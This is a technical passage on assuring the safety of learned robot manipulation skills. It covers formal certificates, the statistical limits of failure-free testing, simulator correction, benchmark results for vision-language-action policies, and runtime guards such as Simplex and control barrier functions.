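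A system's dynamics can be an obstacle to proof, as can its number of state variables. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports a certificate for a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. The method requires a monotone system, where a higher starting state always leads to higher later states. This lets the verifier check a limited number of boundary points instead of the whole space. Robot arms generally aren't monotone, because the motion of one joint can push another in either direction.

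The type of network also affects how much can be proved. Akinwande and colleagues compared three image networks for the braking car, with about ten GPU-hours for each. They proved 120 cells with a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters, 55 with an attention network of similar size, and 10 with an attention network of 1.73 million parameters. But the largest network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

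Vision-language-action models also rely on attention and typically have billions of parameters, so a direct proof for one is far out of reach. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend applying formal methods to the components and interfaces around such models, where engineers can specify correct behaviour.

### Images, contact and soft objects

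Camera images make the proof difficult because no formula gives the image for each state. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a learned model that generates images. The model for the braking car takes the state and a few physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. The proof covers every combination within those ranges. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a simpler model that generates one image per state, which is easier to analyse but leaves out changes in light and weather.

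In either case, the guarantee applies to the generated images. Akinwande and colleagues trained their model on simulated images and acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that it matches the camera it replaces. The bin would be much harder to model than the road. Two numbers describe the car and its obstacle, but 30 loose parts need 180 numbers for their positions and orientations alone, and the worker's gloves and shadow also change the image.

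Contact causes a different problem. An arm in free space moves smoothly, so similar starting states lead to similar results. When the fingers touch a part, the forces change abruptly, and a difference of a millimetre can determine whether the part stays in the grip or slips out. The computed set has to include both outcomes and quickly becomes too large to be useful. Friction enlarges the set further because it varies with oil, dust and wear.

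Proofs about contact are still possible if engineers accept a learned model of it. Shen and Chou's robot pushes a T-shaped object across a table, in simulation and on real hardware, and a neural network predicts how the object will move. Their method computes sets that are guaranteed to contain every movement the network predicts, but the guarantee does not extend to the movements of the real object.

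Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid bracket, but a cable, a bag or a gloved hand can bend in too many ways for a short list of state variables to describe. A hand model with a few joints may be good enough to keep the robot's arm away from a person's hand, but probably not to prove that the robot's fingers won't pinch a fold of the glove as they close.

### Does the theorem apply to the real robot?

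A common objection is that a theorem about a model proves nothing about a machine. This is true of any theorem in engineering, including the separation distance formula in ISO 10218, which assumes steady braking and a person approaching at a known speed. Engineers accept the formula because it contains only a few quantities, which they can measure or set to cautious values. A learned model of contact or camera images has thousands of parameters that nobody can check this way.

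One reply is to prove the property with a margin. The tiny policy above still satisfies its barrier condition if the arm moves 25% faster than commanded and the sensor overestimates the distance by one centimetre, both at once:

1.25 × 0.8 × ReLU(x + 0.01 − 0.06) = x − 0.05

The two errors use up the whole margin. If the sensor overestimates the distance by three centimetres, the gripper can come within three centimetres of the hand, and the guarantee no longer holds.

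Li and colleagues give a general version of this argument. They use a function V that measures how far the robot is from its target state. Suppose each step reduces V by at least 10%, and disturbances then add at most 0.01. If V starts at or below 0.1, it never rises above 0.1, because a 10% reduction from 0.1 is 0.01, enough to cancel the largest disturbance.

Another reply is to measure the model's error and add it to the disturbances. Shen and Chou suggest doing this with statistical bounds on the error, which would make the guarantee for the real robot statistical too.

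Both replies work only for the kinds of error that the engineers have allowed for. The one-dimensional model assumes the arm changes speed instantly. A real arm keeps moving briefly after a command to stop, and a 25% margin doesn't cover this, because 25% of a commanded speed of zero is zero. The model would need the arm's speed as a second state variable.

The objection is weaker against counterexamples, because engineers can test them on the robot. Akinwande and colleagues cite research in which failures found in a learned model also occurred on real systems.

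No one could test the gripper at every distance. The proof reduces the problem to two narrower questions: how much faster than commanded the arm can move, and how much the sensor can overestimate the distance. Engineers still have to measure both for every type of glove and all the lighting in the stated operating conditions.

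## How much can testing show?

Testing a skill on the real arm avoids the weakest step in a proof, which is modeling the camera, the parts and the worker's gloves. However, dangerous failures should be rare, so a test has to run for a very long time without one before it provides much evidence of safety.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose that each handover has the same probability p of a dangerous failure, such as the gripper opening too early, and that handovers don't affect each other. Butler and Finelli apply this model to aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They explain that software seems to fail at random only because its inputs vary, and the same is true of a frozen policy.

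The probability of n handovers in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a long run without failures very unlikely. Engineers commonly accept a 5% chance of being misled by luck, so they look for the p that satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a skill has the same probability p of failing in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this chance to 5% gives np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. If p were higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would end without a failure.

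| Handovers without a dangerous failure | Time at 320 per shift | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | One shift | 1 in 107 |
| 3,000 | About two working weeks | 1 in 1,000 |
| 70,400 | One year of 220 shifts | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7,040,000 | One year with 100 arms | 1 in 2.35 million |

The same calculation works for hours. To show a rate below one dangerous failure in a million hours, the upper edge of performance level d, engineers need about 3 million hours without a failure. One arm working day and night would take 342 years. Those hours would include about 180 million handovers at 60 an hour, or 120 million at the bench's usual 40. The comparison with performance level d is only an illustration, because PFHD covers only random hardware failures.

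Butler and Finelli's own example is more extreme. If a system is allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, its first failure should take about 10¹⁰ hours to appear. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. For an engineer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability of another t hours without a failure, after t₀ hours without one, is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. An engineer can justify more confidence only with other evidence, such as a simple design or a small change to a trusted product, and a new vision-language-action model offers little of either.

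*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Testing can support more modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the limit of testing depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget, so no single number applies to every case. Two weeks of testing can support a claim of one dangerous failure in 1,000 handovers. That might be enough if certified force limits make most of those failures harmless, but not if the parts have sharp edges.

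A single dangerous failure during the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If engineers then correct the skill, they are testing a different product. Littlewood and Strigini note that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that ruling this out seems to require another long run without failures.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Simulated handovers cost almost nothing, but the simulator may be wrong about friction, lighting or the way a part slips. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by running some trials both in simulation and on the real robot:

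estimate = average of all simulations + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose engineers score 760 simulated handovers from 0 to 1, and the average is 0.90. They repeat 60 of them, chosen at random, on the real arm. Those 60 average 0.88 in simulation and 0.80 on the real arm, so the simulated scores are too high by 0.08 on average. Subtracting 0.08 from 0.90 gives a corrected estimate of 0.82.

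Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that picked up toy kitchen items. With 60 real trials alone, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.187 wide, and adding 700 simulations narrowed it to 0.16. Across two policies, the method saved 20% to 25% of the real trials. It saved none when the researchers used only the easier starting positions for one of the policies, because the simulated scores then barely correlated with the real ones.

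The method assumes that the real and simulated trials come from the same range of situations. It also helps much less with rare failures than with averages. Suppose 60 real handovers and a million simulated ones are all safe. The real arm could still fail in situations where the simulator predicts success. The 60 matching pairs show only that this happens in less than about 5% of handovers, and more simulations can't lower that limit.

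### Looking for failures on purpose

Random tests waste most of their trials on easy situations. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) argue that failures tend to cluster in a few regions, which random sampling can miss. Their program first runs simulated scenes that differ as much as possible from those it has already run. Once it has recorded both successes and failures, it trains a small model to predict failure and then favours scenes that are both new and likely to cause failure.

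Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 was one of four models tested on a simple task, picking up one of seven objects. Its success rate was 64.4% under ordinary testing and 34.7% under the search. Neither figure measures how often the model would fail in a factory. Engineers also can't use the second figure in the 3/n formula, because the search deliberately over-represents hard scenes.

A targeted test can support a claim about the failure rate if engineers know how common the difficult situations are. Suppose one handover in 100 involves a loose glove cuff, and engineers test 3,000 such handovers without a dangerous failure. The probability of a dangerous failure in those handovers is then below 1 in 1,000, so loose cuffs add less than 1 in 100,000 to the overall failure probability. Random testing would need about 300,000 handovers to include as many loose cuffs. The engineers still have to test the other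 99% of handovers separately, and targeted testing adds no trials for hazards that nobody thought of.

### Stopping a test early

The 3/n bound requires engineers to fix n in advance rather than stop as soon as the results are clear. A skill that fails in 1% of handovers has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 without a failure. If engineers run five batches of 300 and report only the best one, the chance that it contains no failures rises to 22%.

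*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) develops a sequential test for comparing two policies, which lets engineers check the results after every trial. *AnyRank* (2026) does this for ranking policies. The same idea works for a single skill. Suppose engineers want to show that the handover fails less than once in 100 attempts, and they expect a rate of about one in 1,000. They start with a score of 1 and update it after each trial:

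- After a safe handover, they multiply the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.
- After a dangerous failure, they multiply it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

If the true failure probability is 1% or more, the score doesn't rise on average. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by the same supermartingale argument that supports probabilistic barrier certificates. The engineers can therefore stop testing and accept the claim as soon as the score reaches 20.

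Without any failures, the sequential test takes 332 handovers, compared with 299 for a test of fixed length. But a failure doesn't force the engineers to start again. With one failure, they need 587 handovers in total. They may also give up early on a poor skill, which probably accounts for most of the handovers saved.

### Setting an alarm threshold

Conformal prediction uses past examples to set a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose a program repeatedly scores the risk during each handover. Engineers record the highest score from each of 99 successful handovers and set the alarm just above the 95th lowest. If the next successful handover comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

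This guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. To limit missed failures, engineers need recordings of failures. If they have 19 and set the alarm threshold at the lowest score among them, the chance of missing the next failure is at most 1 in 20. Collecting 19 dangerous failures is easy when a skill fails often but could take years when it rarely fails.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) studied how well a program can predict a robot's failures when conditions change. The program reads a vision-language-action model's internal signals and predicts whether the current attempt will fail. They added recordings with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data, then tested it on a real arm under new conditions. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures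 detected. With Physical Intelligence's π0, the extra recordings raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54, but failures were so common that always predicting failure would have scored 0.73. With a variant called π0-FAST, the program with the extra recordings scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure.

### Successful but unsafe

Tests show that current models can have a high success rate and still often behave unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to two existing sets of simulated tasks, without changing the tasks or retraining the policies. It evaluated 24 policies, three of them on both sets. The checks cover eight kinds of violation, including contact forces above 200 newtons, pushing another object more than 5 millimetres, and tilting a carried object more than 15 degrees. A check applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt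 a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

In the tabletop tasks, 15 policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet 18% to 28% of their runs broke at least one rule. In the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one. The policy with the highest success rate in the kitchen, 81.9%, ranked sixth of nine on safety. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy broke a rule, so the fault may lie partly in the task or the rules.

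The simulated scenes contain no people, and pushing a salt shaker 6 millimetres counts as a violation, so these percentages are not injury rates. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that the simulated contact forces can be wrong. In a small test on a real arm, however, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe. At rates this high, the 3/n bound hardly matters, because a few dozen trials are enough to reveal the problem.

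How long a violation lasts affects how easy it is to detect in a test. In the tabletop runs with excessive force, the force typically stayed above the limit for a single control step, so a slow force sensor or a person watching could easily miss it. Tilted and displaced objects usually stayed that way for dozens of steps.

### The same motion with a different meaning

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy can detect when a familiar movement becomes dangerous. They built pairs of scenes that require nearly the same motion, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove, and trained four models on only the harmless versions. As the models got better at the harmless tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones.

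A robot may fail at a dangerous task because it dropped the object, not because it recognised the danger. Chen and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the robot reached the point just before harm. When the task was to insert an object into a power outlet, one model completed it slightly less often than another (34% against 36%) but reached that point more often (62% against 46%).

Tests on a real arm repeated five pairs of tasks, with 100 trials per condition. In the handover task, a soft mannequin took the place of a baby. The arm completed 89% of the harmless handovers and 82% of the dangerous ones. After training that included examples of refusing, it completed 83% of the harmless handovers and none of the dangerous ones. By the 3/n rule, zero completions in 100 trials puts the true rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. In simulation, the failures that remained after this training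 were concentrated in pairs whose two tasks looked or sounded alike, including the handover pair.

Testing the bin-picking arm with smooth plastic caps therefore provides no evidence about its safety with sharp brackets, even if the arm moves exactly the same way.

### When a camera fails

Most tests assume working sensors. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated two camera faults, a black image and an image that stays frozen while the robot moves. The table shows the results when the robot's wrist camera failed at the start. The policies still had a second camera and readings of the robot's own position. Each figure is a percentage of 150 runs.

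| Model and outcome | Normal camera | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5: completed the task | 95.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| π0.5: moved another object more than 2 cm | 2.0 | 5.3 | 42.7 |
| π0.5: force above 100 newtons for at least five steps | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 |
| GR00T N1.7: completed the task | 99.3 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.7: exceeded a joint speed limit | 0.0 | 3.3 | 82.0 |

Frozen and black camera images both ruin the task, but a frozen image makes the robot move much more violently. With a frozen image, the robot moves almost normally at first, because the old picture is still roughly right, but its commands then drift further from what the situation requires. Black images can be worse once the robot is holding something. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of runs, compared with 2.0% for a frozen image. Without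 readings of the robot's own position, it dropped the object in 28.7% of runs with a black image.

Suh and colleagues also ran ten trials per condition on a real arm controlled by π0.5. The arm succeeded in every trial with normal cameras and in none when the wrist camera was black or frozen. With the other camera black, it succeeded in nine trials, but touched something it shouldn't have in two of those nine. With frozen images, the simulated arm had come closer to its joint limits, but the real arm did not do so consistently.

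Training with black images restored much of the success rate but in some cases increased unwanted contact. An integrator who tests a fix only by its success rate could therefore make the robot more dangerous without noticing.

### When test results stop applying

A test result describes how a skill performs in the conditions tested. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about ordinary software in 1993, and knew of no way then to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. A small change in conditions can have a large effect. Suppose a year of testing has shown fewer than one dangerous failure in 23,500 handovers. The factory then buys new gloves for 5% of its workers, and the skill fails dangerously in 1% of handovers with those gloves. The overall rate is now at least 1 in 2,000, which the earlier testing could not show because it did not include those gloves.

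New parts, a lamp in a different place or a reworded instruction can have the same effect. People's behavior also changes, even when no new equipment is bought. Workers who have used the arm for months may reach for the part earlier than they did in the test, when they were probably more careful.

Repeated trials with the same people also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose ten workers complete 7,000 handovers each without a dangerous failure. If the skill fails for people with a particular habit, such as taking the part with the left hand, these 70,000 handovers can rule out only habits shared by more than about 26% of the workforce, because the sample is only ten people. More handovers by the same workers wouldn't lower that figure.

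### Starting the skill where the planner starts it

The result of a skill test also depends on the situations in which the skill starts. If d(s) is the share of handovers that the planner starts in situation s, and p(s) is the probability of a dangerous failure from there, the overall probability is:

P(failure) = Σ_s d(s) × p(s)

A test rig might place each part squarely in the gripper before the handover begins. In the factory, the carry skill might deliver the part tilted 2% of the time, and the handover might fail dangerously in 5% of those cases. That would be one dangerous failure in 1,000 handovers, or about one every three shifts. Engineers would never see this failure on the rig, however many trials they ran, because every test starts with the part held squarely.

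The planner's mistakes matter too. If it registers the carry skill as finished a second too early, the handover starts while the arm is still moving. If the worker doesn't take the part and the planner tries again, the second handover may start with a hand already close to the gripper. Engineers can find such cases by running the whole system, recording the situation each time the planner starts a handover, and recreating a random sample of these situations on the rig. Checking the contract's assumptions can block some bad starts, but the test must then use the same check with the same sensors.

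Replacing the planner doesn't change p(s), the probability that the handover fails when started in situation s, but it does change d(s), how often the planner starts the handover in that situation. If the new planner starts the handover at most twice as often as the old one in every situation, the overall failure probability can at most double. If it starts the handover in situations that the old planner never produced, the old test provides no bound on the failure probability in those situations.

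## Can a runtime guard make an unproven skill safe?

A runtime guard checks a policy's commands while the robot is working, and changes, blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. It applies the same check regardless of which network produced the command, so engineers can base the safety argument on the guard instead of the policy. This helps only if the guard is easier to verify than the policy, and if engineers can express the hazard as a limit on something the robot can measure.

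### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s. It combines a capable controller that nobody has verified with a simple one that engineers trust. For a robot with learned skills, it has four parts:

- The learned policy proposes a command.
- The monitor measures the robot's state and predicts where the command would take it.
- The switching rule determines whether the command may go to the motors.
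- The fallback controller takes over if it may not.

Before the robot goes into service, engineers calculate the recoverable region, which contains every state from which the fallback can reach a safe state without causing harm on the way. The guard then repeats these steps in every control cycle:

1. The policy computes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the robot's state at the end of the cycle.
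3. If that state is in the recoverable region, the command goes to the motors.
4. Otherwise, the fallback controls the robot.
5. The policy regains control once the robot is well inside the region.

The invariant is that the robot never leaves the recoverable region. It starts there, and both the accepted commands and the fallback keep it there. The fallback can therefore still reach a safe state, however bad the policy's next command is.

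Suppose the bin-picking arm moves at 0.5 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross, and its brakes can decelerate it at 2 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2a = 62.5 millimetres to stop, and it travels 5 millimetres in each 10-millisecond control cycle. If it is 65 millimetres from the boundary, waiting another cycle would leave only 60 millimetres, so the fallback brakes now. A guard that checked only whether the arm had crossed the boundary would react too late.

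Braking to a standstill is a natural fallback for an arm bolted to a bench, but a legged robot that falls over when switched off needs a more complicated one.

*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) describes two practical problems with switching. A small recoverable region makes the fallback take over more often than necessary, but the computation needed to find the largest possible region grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The robot can also chatter, switching rapidly between the policy and the fallback, because the policy steers it back to the boundary each time it regains control. The policy therefore has to wait until the robot is well inside the region before taking over again.

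### A delivery robot with two fallbacks

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the recoverable region by using more than one fallback. The paper's wheeled delivery robot has to stay within one metre of a planned path. One fallback follows the path at up to 1 metre per second and the other at up to 1.5. The slower one can recover from more situations, but the faster one usually returns to the path sooner.

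For each fallback, a program divided the possible positions and headings into cells. It used reachability analysis to find the cells from which the fallback would return to the path without straying more than a metre. This took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. During a drive, the guard estimates how sharply the path is about to bend and accepts the policy's command if at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state.

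In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres. On the real robot, the same rule failed badly until the researchers made the monitor look further ahead:

| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Times the fallback took over | Times the robot broke the one-metre limit | Largest deviation |
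|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The proof was correct, but its model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor response time. A longer lookahead made up for this, but the researchers found the right length by experiment, so the proof doesn't cover it. By the 3/n rule, 70 interventions without a violation show only that fewer than about 4% of interventions would fail.

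The researchers then used the guard with a neural network trained by behaviour cloning, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds. In three drives on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path, and the fallback took over about once per drive, for roughly a second at most. The cell-by-cell calculation would be far harder for the bin-picking example, because a seven-joint arm has 14 state variables, while this robot's error has only two.

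### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A control barrier function guard changes the policy's command as little as possible. Like a barrier certificate, it uses a function B that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. It enforces the barrier condition in each control cycle by solving a small optimisation problem:

minimise |u − u_policy|² over all commands u, subject to dB/dt ≥ −α(B)

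Here u_policy is the policy's command, and α determines how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. If u_policy satisfies the condition, the guard leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the arm must stay 0.3 metres from a worker who is standing still, and the gripper is 0.4 metres away. Then B is the remaining margin of 0.1 metres. With α(B) = 2B, where the gain is 2 per second, the condition limits the closing speed v:

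−v ≥ −2 × 0.1, so v ≤ 0.2 metres per second

If the policy commands 0.5 metres per second towards the worker and 0.3 sideways, the guard reduces the speed towards the worker to 0.2 and keeps the sideways motion. At a margin of 0.05 metres, the limit falls to 0.1 metres per second. If the worker leans in at 0.5 metres per second while the margin is 0.1 metres, the arm has to retreat at 0.3 metres per second.

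The gain must be low enough for the brakes to deliver the deceleration it requires. With a gain of 2, an arm that follows the limit v = 2B must decelerate at 2v, which is 1 metre per second squared at half a metre per second. A gain of 10 would let the arm approach much faster but require five times the deceleration at the same speed. If the brakes can't provide it, the guarantee fails even though the guard solves every optimisation correctly.

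Hess and colleagues compare the two kinds of guard on a vehicle that approaches an obstacle at 6 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The main controller never brakes. Under their formulas, a switching guard brakes fully when 3.6 metres remain. A barrier guard with a gain of 2 starts braking at 6.6 metres, but more gently.

Hess and colleagues conclude that barrier guards avoid the chattering of switching guards. Jäger and colleagues argue that barrier guards also chatter, because small measurement errors near the boundary can turn the correction on and off. Both can be right, since the smooth behaviour in the example depends on exact measurements. Jäger and colleagues also point out that the optimisation may have no solution, for example when two people approach from opposite sides and the arm can't retreat from both.

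A third kind of guard, the predictive safety filter, searches for a complete motion that starts with a command close to the policy's and ends in a region known to be safe. This gives the policy more freedom than a small precomputed region would, but the calculation is harder to finish on time.

### Putting the ISO 10218 distance rule into the guard

The classical separation rule is restrictive partly because it assumes that an approaching person keeps walking at the same speed. Parma and colleagues used the person's measured acceleration instead. In their barrier function, B is the smallest distance predicted during an emergency stop, minus a fixed allowance of 0.25 metres.

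The system reacts in 0.15 seconds and the arm brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. If the arm moves towards a person at 0.5 metres per second, it takes 0.35 seconds to stop and covers 0.125 metres. A person walking towards it at a steady 1.6 metres per second covers 0.56 metres in that time. With an allowance of about 0.25 metres, the arm must begin to stop when they are 0.94 metres apart. If the person is already slowing down by 3 metres per second squared, they cover only 0.38 metres, and 0.75 metres is enough. The allowance must then cover cases where the person stops slowing down.

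One version of the controller could steer freely around the person and reached only 63% of the points on its path. The other version could slow down as well as steer, and had a limit on how far it could stray from the path. It reached 93% of the points and completed 789 laps at 81% of the planned pace, compared with 41 laps under the classical rule. The limit also matters for safety, because an arm that swerves to avoid a person can hit something else.

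Tests on a real Universal Robots UR10e arm showed two weaknesses. When a person moved quickly towards the arm, the predicted distance sometimes fell below the minimum while the arm was still approaching, because the arm couldn't reverse immediately. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger allowance, which would reduce the productivity gain. The solver also missed its two-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles per second, and the arm then repeated its previous command. A single repeat lasts only two milliseconds and is probably harmless, but a safety assessor would want a limit on how many can occur in a row.

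### A guard for a vision-language-action model

The controllers in Parma and colleagues' experiments followed ordinary planned paths. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, put a barrier guard behind π0.5, a learned vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, without retraining it. The guard works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the single obstacle most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
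2. An object detector finds that obstacle in the image, and depth cameras measure its shape.
3. The guard encloses the obstacle and the gripper in two ellipsoids and uses the distance between them as B.
4. It finds the closest command to the model's own that keeps the ellipsoids apart.

The optimisation takes 0.356 milliseconds, less than 2% of each control cycle. Hu and colleagues tested the guard in 1,600 simulated runs with household objects near the target or in the robot's path:

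| | π0.5 alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| No collision, gripper can move but not turn | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| No collision, gripper can move and turn | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Task completed, gripper can move but not turn | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Task completed, gripper can move and turn | 57.8% | 67.5% |

This is a large improvement, but nearly a third of the runs with full movement still had a collision, despite a theorem that the gripper can't hit the obstacle. The theorem assumes that the system identifies the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid completely encloses it. The vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, and the detector sometimes put it in the wrong place. To remove stray measurements, the software also discards the farthest 20% of the obstacle's points, which can cut off a real part of the obstacle. The guard protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still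 hit something.

The guard can also move the arm into situations that were rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high positions. The policy then sometimes behaves erratically and fails to finish the task. In the longest tasks with full movement, the guard reduced the success rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues recommend adding more of these situations to the training data.

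A guard that treated the worker's hand as an obstacle would prevent the bin-picking arm from completing the handover. A guard for this skill would have to allow contact and limit speed and force instead.

### When can engineers replace the policy without repeating the safety argument?

If the safety argument depends only on the guard, a manufacturer could retrain the policy every month and leave the argument unchanged. This would suit usage level D, where separate safety functions control the risk whatever the AI does. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when this is valid. Their conditions are:

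- The guard computes a set of permitted commands, and this set contains no unsafe command.
- Every command outside the set triggers a fallback that engineers have verified.
- The policy has no other way to reach the motors.

The probability of a safety violation is then at most Γ + Σε_t + η. Γ is the probability that the robot's true state is ever outside the range estimated from its sensors. ε_t is the probability of an error in computing the permitted set at step t, and η is the risk that remains in the verified design, including the fallback. No term depends on the policy, so the limit still holds if someone replaces the policy during operation, even with one designed to cause harm. A worse policy does make the fallback take over more often.

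Many systems instead check each proposed command separately. Suppose a learned program judges whether a motion is safe and wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe ones. If a policy generates several motions and executes the first one accepted, and all of them are unsafe, the probability of accepting at least one of k motions is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If the program has a 5% chance of error on each motion and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 40% over 10 motions and 92% over 50. If the program makes the same error on every motion, repeated attempts add no risk. Engineers rarely know how closely the errors are related, so the 5% measured for a single motion is a poor guide to the risk from a policy that may try again.

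A barrier guard with exact measurements avoids this problem. It determines the permitted speed from the robot's state before it considers any command, so ten attempts are no riskier than one. Shielding works the same way in reinforcement learning. A program uses a finite-state model to calculate which actions are safe in each state, and the policy may choose only from those. The skill-level check by Ascari and colleagues was a probabilistic version of shielding.

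When measurements are inexact, the permitted set must be safe in every state consistent with the sensor readings. In the earlier example, if the gripper could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45 metres from the worker, the margin could be as small as 0.05 metres, so the speed limit falls from 0.2 to 0.1 metres per second. The ranges must also hold for all measurements at once. If each of an arm's 14 state variables has a separate 95% range and the errors are independent, all 14 true values are within their ranges only 49% of the time.

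Some uncertainty is impossible to resolve with better software. Suppose a finger hidden behind a part looks almost the same to the camera as no finger. Let δ be how well the sensors can tell the two situations apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Let β be the share of harmless grasps that the guard blocks, and α the risk that it permits the grasp when a finger is there. Wan and colleagues prove that:

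α + β + δ ≥ 1

If δ is 0.1 and the guard blocks only 5% of harmless grasps, it permits at least 85% of the grasps that would trap a finger. The integrator can add a better sensor, redesign the bin so that fingers can't get behind the parts, or limit the gripper's force so that closing on a finger is harmless. If none of these is possible, the arm must not grasp.

The analysis also assumes a single guard between the policy and the motors. A robot with separate guards for its arm and its gripper needs a new calculation.

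### What the guard itself needs

If the safety argument relies on the guard, the guard is a safety function. For most industrial arms, it then needs performance level d, including suitable hardware and a controlled development process. The published guards are research software running on ordinary computers. Parma and colleagues' solver is written in Python and runs on a desktop processor, and VLSA was timed on a gaming graphics card. Jäger and colleagues timed 81,749 decisions, which took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Even the longest was well within the 50-millisecond control cycle, but these measurements don't prove that no decision could take longer, and Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis.

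An integrator could already use such a guard in front of a certified speed and separation monitor. The guard would slow the arm early enough to avoid most emergency stops, and the safety argument would rely only on the certified monitor. The arm would still have to stay within the monitor's more cautious limits, so it would lose much of the productivity that Parma and colleagues gained.

The sensors often determine how much protection the guard can provide. Hess and colleagues express the risk as a product:

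rate of severe harm = R × P(critical event) × P(not controlled) × P(severe harm)

R is the rate of hazardous behaviour, and each probability is conditional on the previous event. Suppose a policy makes a hazardous movement once an hour, one in ten of these endangers the worker, and one in ten uncontrolled events causes severe harm. Without a guard, there would be one severe injury per 100 hours. A perfect guard would reduce the third factor, the probability that the guard fails, to zero. But if the guard's camera misses the worker's hand 1% of the time, even a rigorous proof can't bring that factor below 0.01 for movements where the guard needs to see the hand, and there would be one severe injury per 10,000 hours.

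The guard's code may be the easiest part to verify, since Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. Such a proof can show that the code correctly computes the permitted set from the guard's model, but not that the model has the right stopping distance. That kind of error sent the delivery robot 11 metres off its path.

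Hess and colleagues expect guards to reduce testing, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the reduction. For some systems, certifying the safe region can take as much effort as validating the controller itself. Engineers still have to identify the hazards and define the operating conditions.

### Can a learned detector act as the guard?

A learned failure detector uses images or a policy's internal signals to predict that something is about to go wrong. It could recognise dangers that are hard to express as a formula, such as a worker who looks away while reaching for a part.

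*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three general-purpose models, with no special training for the task, on recordings from mobile robots. The models had to classify 34,912 images as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The best settings classified about 73% correctly, but none of the 96 settings recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe images. Most images were safe, so a model could score well overall while missing almost all the unsafe ones.

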